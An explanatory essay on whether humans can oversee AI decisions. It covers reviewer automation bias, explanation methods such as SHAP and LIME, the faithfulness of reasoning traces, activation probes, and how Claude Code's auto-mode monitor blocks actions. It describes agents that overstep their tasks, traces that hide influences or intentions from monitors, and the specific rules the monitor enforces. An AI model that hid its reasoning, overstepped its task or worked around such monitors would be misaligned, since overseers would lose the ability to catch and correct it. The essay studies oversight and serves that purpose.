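*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour in an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task. Policies they wrote themselves blocked even less of this overreach than approving actions one by one did.

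In the Anthropic study, the prompt showed testers the command, which was clearly dangerous whatever the model's reason for issuing it, so opacity cannot explain the misses. Many testers had probably not read the prompt properly, and an explanation of the model's reasoning would have given them more to read.

Some approval prompts leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A better prompt could show what the command would do to the user's files without explaining the model. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

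### Automation bias, habit and rare errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, as when a safety driver relies on the car to notice a pedestrian. They make commission errors when they follow a system's wrong advice despite contrary evidence, such as when a loan officer signs a refusal even though the applicant's payslips contradict the income figure. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that professional pilots in classic flight-simulator studies made such errors about 55% of the time, even when they had the information to catch the problem.

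A reviewer who agrees with a wrong output may not be biased, because they might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. A bank could measure this by asking officers to record a provisional decision before they see the score.

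People also become less attentive when they watch for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, although the jumps were just as visible. The Uber car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it killed Elaine Herzberg, according to The Parliament Magazine.

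Errors are harder to find when they are rare, even in a short task. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Rare errors also make careful checking seem like a waste of time. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and it takes 30 seconds to read a command properly. A developer who read every command would spend more than eight hours reading for each dangerous one. Approving commands without reading them would almost always do no harm, so the habit would grow stronger. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort or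 when they thought well of AI.

People may check one kind of output carefully and another hardly at all. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the survey cannot show whether this explains the difference.

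Making overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act intends, may not be enough to prevent it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

### Faulty work that passes its tests

Reviewers do better when they have several minutes for each decision, but they still miss most faults that give no warning. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed its tests in two, and faulty code that passed its tests in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

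Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results, or 39%. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the fault, so the difference does not prove that more time leads to better detection. Success rates ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

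Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had found the fault. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking a bank's officers how sure they are therefore cannot establish that they review refusals well.

Seeing the agent fail may have made participants more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that one good result may be enough to restore a reviewer's trust, though the numbers are small and the 11 tasks involved only six people.

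The participants could read every line of the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. They did not need to know why the agent had made a mistake to find it, because it was in the code in front of them. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners caught 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Dissanayake and colleagues found no such relationship between experience of using AI agents and the share of faults caught.

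### Ninety-six seconds per decision

Even a skilled and attentive reviewer needs enough time to check each decision. Suppose the loan officer's workload rises to 300 refusals a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the officer would have 96 seconds for each file. If it takes 20 minutes to compare an application with the payslips and bank statements, one officer can properly review 24 files a day, and the bank would need 13 officers to review all 300.

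One officer could instead read a sample of the files carefully, but that does not always catch more errors than skimming them all. Suppose a 96-second skim catches 10% of wrongful refusals and a 20-minute review catches 80%. In the time it takes to skim all 300 files, the officer could properly review 24. Reviewing 24 files chosen at random would catch only 6.4% of the wrongful refusals on average, because the sample covers 8% of the files. If the 24 most doubtful files contained half of the wrongful refusals, reviewing those would catch 40%. To choose them, the bank needs to know where the model tends to go wrong, which testing can partly show.

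In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about using the system's known strengths and weaknesses to guide their checks, or about concentrating on borderline cases.

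Some organisations have given reviewers very little time to check each decision. ProPublica, an American news organisation, and The Capitol Forum investigated the health insurer Cigna. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software flagged claims for tests and treatments that were not on its approved list for the patient's diagnosis, and its doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

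At that speed, doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. At four minutes each, they would have spent 20,000 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work for 60 doctors. Cigna's own target for deciding requests to approve treatment in advance was four minutes, and its medical directors complained that even this was too short to do a good job, according to a later report republished by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation.

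Cigna (2023) replied that the process used simple software to match codes, not AI, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It also said it automatically paid 94% of the claims subject to this review. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to answer further questions.

If the software worked as Cigna described, doctors could have used the company's published coverage policies to find out exactly why it had flagged a claim, so opacity did not contribute to the problem. The doctors' duty was also clear enough to breach. In a 2023 lawsuit reported by The Hospitalist, two members of Cigna health plans alleged that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that California requires. But doctors who signed in 1.2 seconds could hardly have protected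 any patient.

### What reviewers have reason to do

Cigna's doctors also had little reason to slow down. ProPublica reports that they received monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a denial. When it considered adding a nerve test to the software's list in 2014, it expected to reject about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. Even with more transparent software, a doctor who opened every file would have fallen behind colleagues and cost the company money.

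The EU's Joint Research Centre tested what reviewers do when they know that a system discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. One group decided without AI, a second saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how it graded each characteristic.

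The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, but those who saw the discriminatory AI's advice favoured men. Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode both systems partly to suit their own preferences, so their overrides did not reliably correct the discrimination.

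The experiment paid participants more if the applicant they chose performed well, but did not reward fairness. Most would have made more money by always following the AI, even the discriminatory one. In follow-up interviews, participants tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the system. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

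Incentives may also explain why studies of automation bias disagree. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks that suited their work. Several of the nine paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, to make unfamiliar judgments, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Paid testers in a staged coding environment may be more like these workers than like a developer protecting a live database.

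### Does a person improve the decision?

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion and 7 call for meaningful human input. Green concludes that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that any of these policies rely on. Police in London, for example, thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from algorithms' advice, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining defendants the algorithms had recommended releasing.

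Green also objects that these policies make flawed systems seem safe. An agency can defend an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision, and then blame that employee when something goes wrong. Green argues that if officials expect staff to override an algorithm often, they should improve it or stop using it.

But the value of human review depends heavily on the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. To compare results across tasks, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. People working with AI scored 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone, a small effect, but 0.64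 higher than people alone. So AI usually helped people, but using only the better of the two would on average have worked better still.

When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

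They illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments that used the same design, interface and pool of participants for several tasks. In two of these tasks the AI was right 73% of the time:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

This comparison counts against the second premise of the argument from opacity, that people need access to a system's grounds to recognise its bad decisions. The people classifying birds corrected many of the AI's errors because they could judge the pictures themselves. The people reading hotel reviews had little ability to judge the reviews themselves, and their involvement lowered accuracy by four percentage points. Opacity could matter more for them, because they would need some other way to tell when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro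 and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average.

Average accuracy may undervalue a supervisor whose main job is to prevent disasters. A person who wrongly stops 40 harmless commands but prevents the deletion of a production database has made more errors than they corrected, but the company may still be glad that person was supervising. Anthropic's testers rarely prevented the serious errors either, yet Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Such reviews would be less frequent, and the reviewer would know in advance that the action mattered, so people might well do better than they did in the experiment.

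### Where reviewers add value

People can improve an AI system's decisions when they make different mistakes from the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined the judgements of several people and several AI systems were the most accurate, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes. Some of this advantage may be lost if a doctor sees the AI's diagnosis first and then approves it, repeating the AI's mistake.

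Green notes that asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve the result. Independent information also helps. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an algorithm to help decide which reports of neglect and abuse to investigate. One evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors. They could consider what the person making the report had said, which probably helped them notice scores that made no sense.

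Feedback may also help. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 28% of silent faults in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Loan officers rarely get such feedback on refusals.

Faas and colleagues draw on a framework by Sterz and colleagues in which an effective overseer needs four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own attention and conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. Opacity mainly threatens the overseer's knowledge. Anthropic's testers had the power to refuse and could read the dangerous command, so they more likely lacked attention or motivation. Cigna's doctors had medical knowledge but lacked the time and incentive to use it. A loan officer with plenty of time and motivation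 may still lack knowledge if nothing in the file contradicts the score.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an overseer can catch errors only if they are detectable. This depends partly on the overseer's skill, which may decline as the system takes over the work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI gets little practice at drafting, and may become worse at noticing that a clause is missing. The World Economic Forum therefore recommends regular practice without the system, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. A bank could have its officers decide some applications without seeing the model's score, which would also show how often they disagree with the model.

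## Do explanations and written reasoning show a supervisor why a system decided?

When nothing in an applicant's file contradicts a low score, a loan officer needs another way to judge the score. Developers offer tools that report which of the applicant's details affected it. Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. If these accounts show the real grounds for a decision while the supervisor can still act, the third premise of the argument from opacity is false.

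### One refusal, several explanations

Consider again the applicant who missed three payments while she was in hospital. Suppose the bank lends only to people who score at least 500, and she scored 412. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the model uses only her income and her missed payments. An analyst changes these details, reruns the model and gets these scores:

| Income | Missed payments | Score |
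|---|---|---|
| €24,000 (hers) | 3 (hers) | 412 |
| €24,000 | 0 | 520 |
| €36,000 | 3 | 500 |
| €36,000 | 0 | 560 |

A feature attribution divides the credit or blame for a score among the applicant's details. The most common kind uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. The analyst picks a reference applicant, here someone with an income of €36,000 and no missed payments, and replaces the reference details with the real applicant's one at a time. If income goes first, it lowers the score by 40 points, and the missed payments then lower it by another 108. In the opposite order, the missed payments lower it by 60 and income by 88. Averaging over both orders gives 64 points for income and 84 for the missed payments, which add up to the gap between the reference applicant's score of 560 and the real applicant's 412.

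With d details, the Shapley value of detail i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other details. v(S) is the score when the model receives the applicant's own values for the details in S and reference values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the details in S come before i. With 20 details, an exact calculation requires scores for about a million sets, so in practice programs such as SHAP estimate the result.

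LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the scores. The weights in the formula describe how the score changes for people similar to her. Suppose the model treats two, three and four missed payments alike. If the copies all have between two and four, LIME will give missed payments a weight of about zero, although they lowered her score by 84 points according to the Shapley calculation. Neither figure is a mistake, because the Shapley calculation compares her with somebody who missed no payments, while LIME compares her with people who missed about as many as she did.

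A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. An algorithm usually searches for altered details that produce a different output while staying as close as possible to the originals (Huang and Grote, 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*). This applicant would have got the loan with an income of €36,000, or with no missed payments. She hears about whichever change the software counts as smaller, €12,000 more in income or three fewer missed payments.

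For images, the counterpart of a feature attribution is a saliency map. Software estimates how strongly each part of a scan affects the output, for example by covering that part or altering it slightly, and colours the scan accordingly.

### Why explanations of the same decision disagree

The choice of reference can change which detail ranks first. Suppose the analyst compares the applicant with a typical successful borrower, who earns €50,000, has missed no payments and scores 620. Suppose also that this borrower would score 560 with three missed payments. The applicant's income then accounts for 124 points and her missed payments still account for 84. The officer would see income listed first, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

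Researchers have proposed many ways to choose the reference. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compare eight versions of Shapley values in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (XAI means explainable AI). According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), much of the disagreement between methods arises because they calculate different quantities. It cites a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It also cites a proof that no method can satisfy all of a short list of intuitive requirements, so better software cannot remove the problem entirely.

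Explanation methods can also disagree about credit models. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs to a credit-risk model, but LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. An officer who saw only the top four factors could get quite different impressions from the two methods.

Minor technical choices can change explanations too. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens when a data engineer groups exact ages into bands. The grouping changed at most 5.8% of the model's decisions. But in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, the importance that SHAP gave to age changed substantially while the decision stayed the same. LIME's results also varied more when the researchers reran it.

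Explanations can also mislead when a model's inputs are correlated. Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England tested four popular explanation methods on artificial data, where they knew how much each of 50 inputs mattered (*Explainability in machine learning*, 2026). When the inputs were unrelated, the methods recovered the true order of importance almost perfectly. When the inputs were mildly correlated, as they often are in credit data, median agreement with the true order typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. They compared the explanations with the formula that generated the data, not with what each model had learned, so some of the errors may lie in the models. Either way, an officer who reads the ranking as a guide to what makes people default will be misled.

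An explanation short enough to read in a minute must also leave things out. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues that for any permitted level of error, an explanation of a complex model must have some minimum complexity. It is mathematically impossible to comply with a law that requires a simpler explanation within the same error limit.

### When the explanation is right and the decision is wrong

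Even if the explanation is accurate and the missed payments did lower the applicant's score by 84 points, the officer still has to judge whether they should have.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that common explanation methods reveal much less about whether a decision should be overturned than people assume. A counterfactual might show that an applicant who was refused a loan would have got it with €200 more income. If two people that similar ought to get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be approving the person with the higher income. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's score. This suggests that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere among similar applicants, but her own refusal may still be correct. Most models make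 some errors, so neither finding is enough to overturn the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify better evidence. The bank's records may be wrong, for instance by including a court judgment against someone with the same name. The applicant may have relevant information that the model never used, such as the letter from the hospital. Equally good models may also give different results for her.

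The bank could get this last kind of evidence by training 100 models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random starting point. Suppose all of them do about equally well in tests, but 60 would refuse her and 40 would approve her. Whichever answer her details justify, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. The chance that the bank's decision is wrong is therefore at least 40%, unless the bank has a reason to prefer the model it used. The bank could calculate this split before sending the letter and pass evenly divided cases to its most experienced officers. A unanimous vote would be less informative, because the models learned from the same data and may share a mistake.

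People can use all of this evidence without knowing why the model refused her. The evidence therefore weakens the second premise of the argument from opacity, that recognising a bad decision requires access to the reasons for it, more than it weakens the third.

Huang and Grote similarly find counterfactuals inefficient at exposing errors in data or computation. If the explanation mentions only income, an applicant has no particular reason to check whether the bank recorded her missed payments correctly. They suggest letting people test a limited number of changes themselves. An officer with this tool could enter zero missed payments for the woman who was in hospital and see the score rise to 520. This would show that the refusal depended on those payments, which makes the discharge letter relevant. The explanation helps the officer find a fact worth checking, but the letter justifies granting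 the loan.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

An early large experiment found little benefit from explanations. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues asked online workers to answer law school admission questions or to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive. An AI system gave its answer and its confidence, and some participants also saw an explanation, such as the words that had most influenced the answer. On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time.

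The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, where people could easily recognise most of the AI's mistakes by themselves, explanations improved their accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong.

More recent experiments mostly repeat this pattern. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a statistically significant change. Overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 65%, because following advice that is usually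 right tends to improve accuracy. People would have reached 75% if they had always followed the advice.

Some participants also saw the AI's two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, people treated this as confirmation and overrode only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the combined result. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed. When the assessments conflicted, seeing them made no difference to what people did.

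Fluent written justifications do not seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. A language model gave them a prediction and, for most participants, a written justification that ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. The justifications did not significantly change participants' accuracy, but there was evidence that they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

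These experiments did not use experts, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested explanations on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Across 3,735 case reviews, none of the eight kinds of Shapley explanation reliably improved accuracy. With three of them, the odds that an analyst reported greater confidence rose by about half.

Doctors' experience with saliency maps is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. When the maps led the neurosurgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were for the worse. Saliency maps did not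 change the diagnoses of 45 emergency department physicians who used them in their normal work.

A saliency map can expose an error when it highlights something a doctor knows is irrelevant. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives examples such as surgical staples and pen marks on the skin. A map that highlights a suspicious patch of tissue is less useful, because the model may have found the right place and still misclassified it. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, one surgeon complained that the map showed where the system was looking but not how confident it was.

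Some explanations do better. Ud Din and colleagues report improvements when clinicians saw similar past cases, or arguments both for and against a diagnosis, probably because this made them compare alternatives. The two studies that most directly tested whether such designs reduce over-reliance had only 16 and 10 clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians overall to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Mishra and colleagues suggest why explanations often fail. Theirs described how the AI had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car.

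### Would a readable model be better?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models, which people can read directly. The bank could replace its model with a points table. Every applicant might start with 560 points, lose 60 for any missed payments in the past three years and lose 40 for an income under €30,000. The applicant from the hospital would score 460, and the officer could read the reasons for her refusal in the table instead of estimating them with SHAP or LIME.

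Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, arguing that the loss is often zero. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) partly supports this. Its compact model was less accurate on average than the best methods, but it closed much of the gap while using 14 to 28 times fewer components. The most accurate model was also designed to be readable, though it was much larger.

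*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that an accurate black box with explanations gives up little of what a readable model would have shown. It compared pairs of people, one with the outcome in question and one without, and measured how often a model gave the higher score to the right person. A black box did so 91.7% of the time and a readable model 90.0%. A predictor built only from the black box's SHAP explanations reached 89.5%. This is a good argument about the model's general behaviour, which a bank's analysts need to understand. It is weaker for the officer, who needs to know about one applicant and may get a different answer from each explanation method.

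*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested readable rules on decisions about 21,574 donated kidneys. When two interpretable models both supported a decision, the rules were essentially as accurate as a more complex model. Most of the extra errors came from kidneys where only one of the two models supported the decision. A hospital could let readable rules settle the clear cases, but those cases need supervision least.

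Readable models are a realistic option for loans, where the data fit in a table. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), they are likely to lose more accuracy when the data are complex and the patterns subtle. Nobody can write a points table that does the work of a coding agent. Even for loans, a points table would not show whether a particular applicant would have repaid.

### What a reasoning trace can leave out

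Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, seems to give a supervisor the reasons they need to evaluate a decision. For example, a coding agent might write in its trace that the database it is about to delete is probably a test copy. The supervisor can check this before approving the command. The check would be harder with only a list of the inputs that influenced the decision.

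But the trace is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. The model calculates each word through many layers of a neural network, and only the chosen word appears in the text. Developers also train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. This encourages a model to write whatever helps it reach the answer, but doesn't encourage it to disclose everything that influenced it.

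Researchers test for omissions by making a controlled change to the model's surroundings and checking whether the trace shows why its behaviour changed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes such tests. For example, a bank could give a language model the same loan file twice, the second time with a note that the branch manager dislikes the applicant. If the model approves the first version and refuses the second, the note probably made the difference. If the second trace discusses only the applicant's income, it omits the note's influence and gives a more acceptable reason instead.

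Such tests have shown that traces sometimes do not reflect how a model reached its answer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this limitation as central. The tests also understate the supervisor's difficulty, because the researchers know what they planted, while a supervisor reading a real trace does not know what to look for.

Reasoning traces are more likely to omit some influences than others. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, in a set of tests called MonitorBench, traces reveal less when a planted cue mainly changes the final answer than when it also shapes the steps in between. A model can adopt a suggested answer without writing out any work, so the suggestion need not appear in the trace, but a condition the model has to reason about is harder to leave out.

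Written reasoning gave researchers some grounds for optimism in 2025. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues noted that language models could do sophisticated multi-step reasoning only by writing it down. A model planning something complicated and harmful would therefore probably leave signs of it in the text. In OpenAI's tests that year, monitors given a model's written reasoning clearly outperformed monitors given only its actions, and longer reasoning was generally more revealing.

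### How newer models and training change traces

That optimism depended on models needing to write out their reasoning, which they now need to do less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what the leading developers have disclosed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and said Astra could complete far more tasks without any written reasoning. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still found the reasoning traces legible and informative and found no spontaneous attempts to obscure them. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models.

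According to press reports cited by Davies and Bearman, Astra's design lets it do more of its reasoning internally, by passing information through the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, a supervisor could have a readable and accurate written trace that covers only part of the reasoning.

A model might also deliberately write a misleading trace. Before Astra, OpenAI tested whether models could control what appeared in their traces and found that they struggled, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer or received more training after their initial phase. These results are reassuring about deliberate concealment, but they reveal little about reasoning that a model never needs to write down.

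Training can make a model's written reasoning, or trace, less informative. Korbak and colleagues warned that traces may drift away from language people can read as developers scale up training that rewards only results. Rewarding the trace itself, for example for being short or inoffensive, may make it a less faithful account. The most direct danger is penalising a model whenever its trace reveals bad intentions. Davies and Bearman point out that this pressures the model to hide the intention instead of changing its behaviour.

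Developers can also train models to write more informative traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep in its trace the distinctions that matter for its output. The method made it easier to predict the model's safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. Weaker traces are therefore partly a result of developers' choices, and a developer might accept some drawbacks to avoid them. Competition makes this harder, since each developer may hesitate to accept those drawbacks unless its rivals do too.

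Outsiders cannot easily tell how serious the decline is. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five indicators, including how easily people can follow a model's reasoning traces, how faithful the traces are, and how much reading them adds to watching the model's actions alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each reported only some of the five, mostly using private tests that nobody else can repeat or compare.

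### Reading a model's internal activity

If the text leaves out part of the reasoning, researchers can try to examine the model's calculations instead. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe can then check new activations while the model runs.

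A probe gives a supervisor a warning but little explanation. If it gives a 90% chance that an answer is deceptive, the supervisor has reason to stop and investigate, but does not know what the deception is about or what led to it. The probe may also miss kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training examples. *Monitorability Is Trainable* found that training a model to write more informative traces also improved the predictions of activation probes, so developers may not have to choose between the two. But *Beyond Training* still classed this kind of monitoring as "research-stage" in September 2026. A bank that uses a model only through the provider's interface would also normally have to rely on the provider to run the probe.

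### Which accounts arrive in time?

Speed is no longer the main obstacle to explaining a loan model's decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate Shapley values directly, which produced each explanation in milliseconds. A what-if tool only has to rerun the loan model, and a points table needs no extra calculation. The officer can have any of these before the refusal goes out if the bank supplies them and allows a few minutes to use them.

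A system also writes its trace before it takes the resulting action, but people read slowly. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word trace takes 20 minutes to read, and a coding agent may produce many in a day. Some supervisors cannot see the full text. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI gave users of its reasoning models only summaries, while Anthropic offered a setting that returned the full trace. A summary may leave out a sentence that would have alarmed the reader. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which reports OpenAI's tests, found that asking the model follow-up questions can make its reasoning easier to monitor, but the action has to wait while the model answers.

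The third premise, that an opaque system gives the supervisor no access to its grounds in time, is therefore too strong. Supervisors can often get a partial account in time. It is most useful when it contains a claim they can check, such as a missed payment that has an innocent explanation or a database that is supposedly only a test copy. But they usually cannot tell from the account what it leaves out. If the PocketOS agent's trace had never mentioned the backups, a supervisor reading it could not have told whether the model had considered them.

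## Can a second AI system do the supervising in real time?

A supervisor who has no time to read a coding agent's reasoning before each command could leave the check to a monitor, an automated system that examines another system's actions or reasoning. A monitor can check thousands of actions a day, and the one in Claude Code did equally well at the start and end of long sessions. But a monitor is often an AI model itself, so nobody may be able to explain how it reaches its verdicts.

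### How Anthropic's monitor checks an action

In March 2026 Anthropic described how the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode worked. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the company's own language models.

Some actions never reach the monitor. Claude Code lets the agent read files and search text without a check, because neither can change anything. The agent can also edit files inside the project's folder without a check, where developers can review the changes in the version history. Claude Code also applies narrow rules that the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter, but ignores broad ones, such as permission to start Python.

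Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands and changes to files outside the project. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, first gives a yes or no without written reasoning. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the same model examines the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. This slower check mainly releases harmless actions that the filter stopped.

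The monitor's instructions include more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of stored data, searches for passwords the agent could use, and attempts to switch off logging. The monitor must judge what a command would do, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor must evaluate the script's contents, which a permission prompt showing only "python3 setup.py" would hide. It must also decide whether the user authorised the action. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it does not authorise the agent to change anything.

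A blocked agent is told why it was blocked and instructed to find a safer method without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the program ends.

### Why the monitor does not see the agent's reasoning

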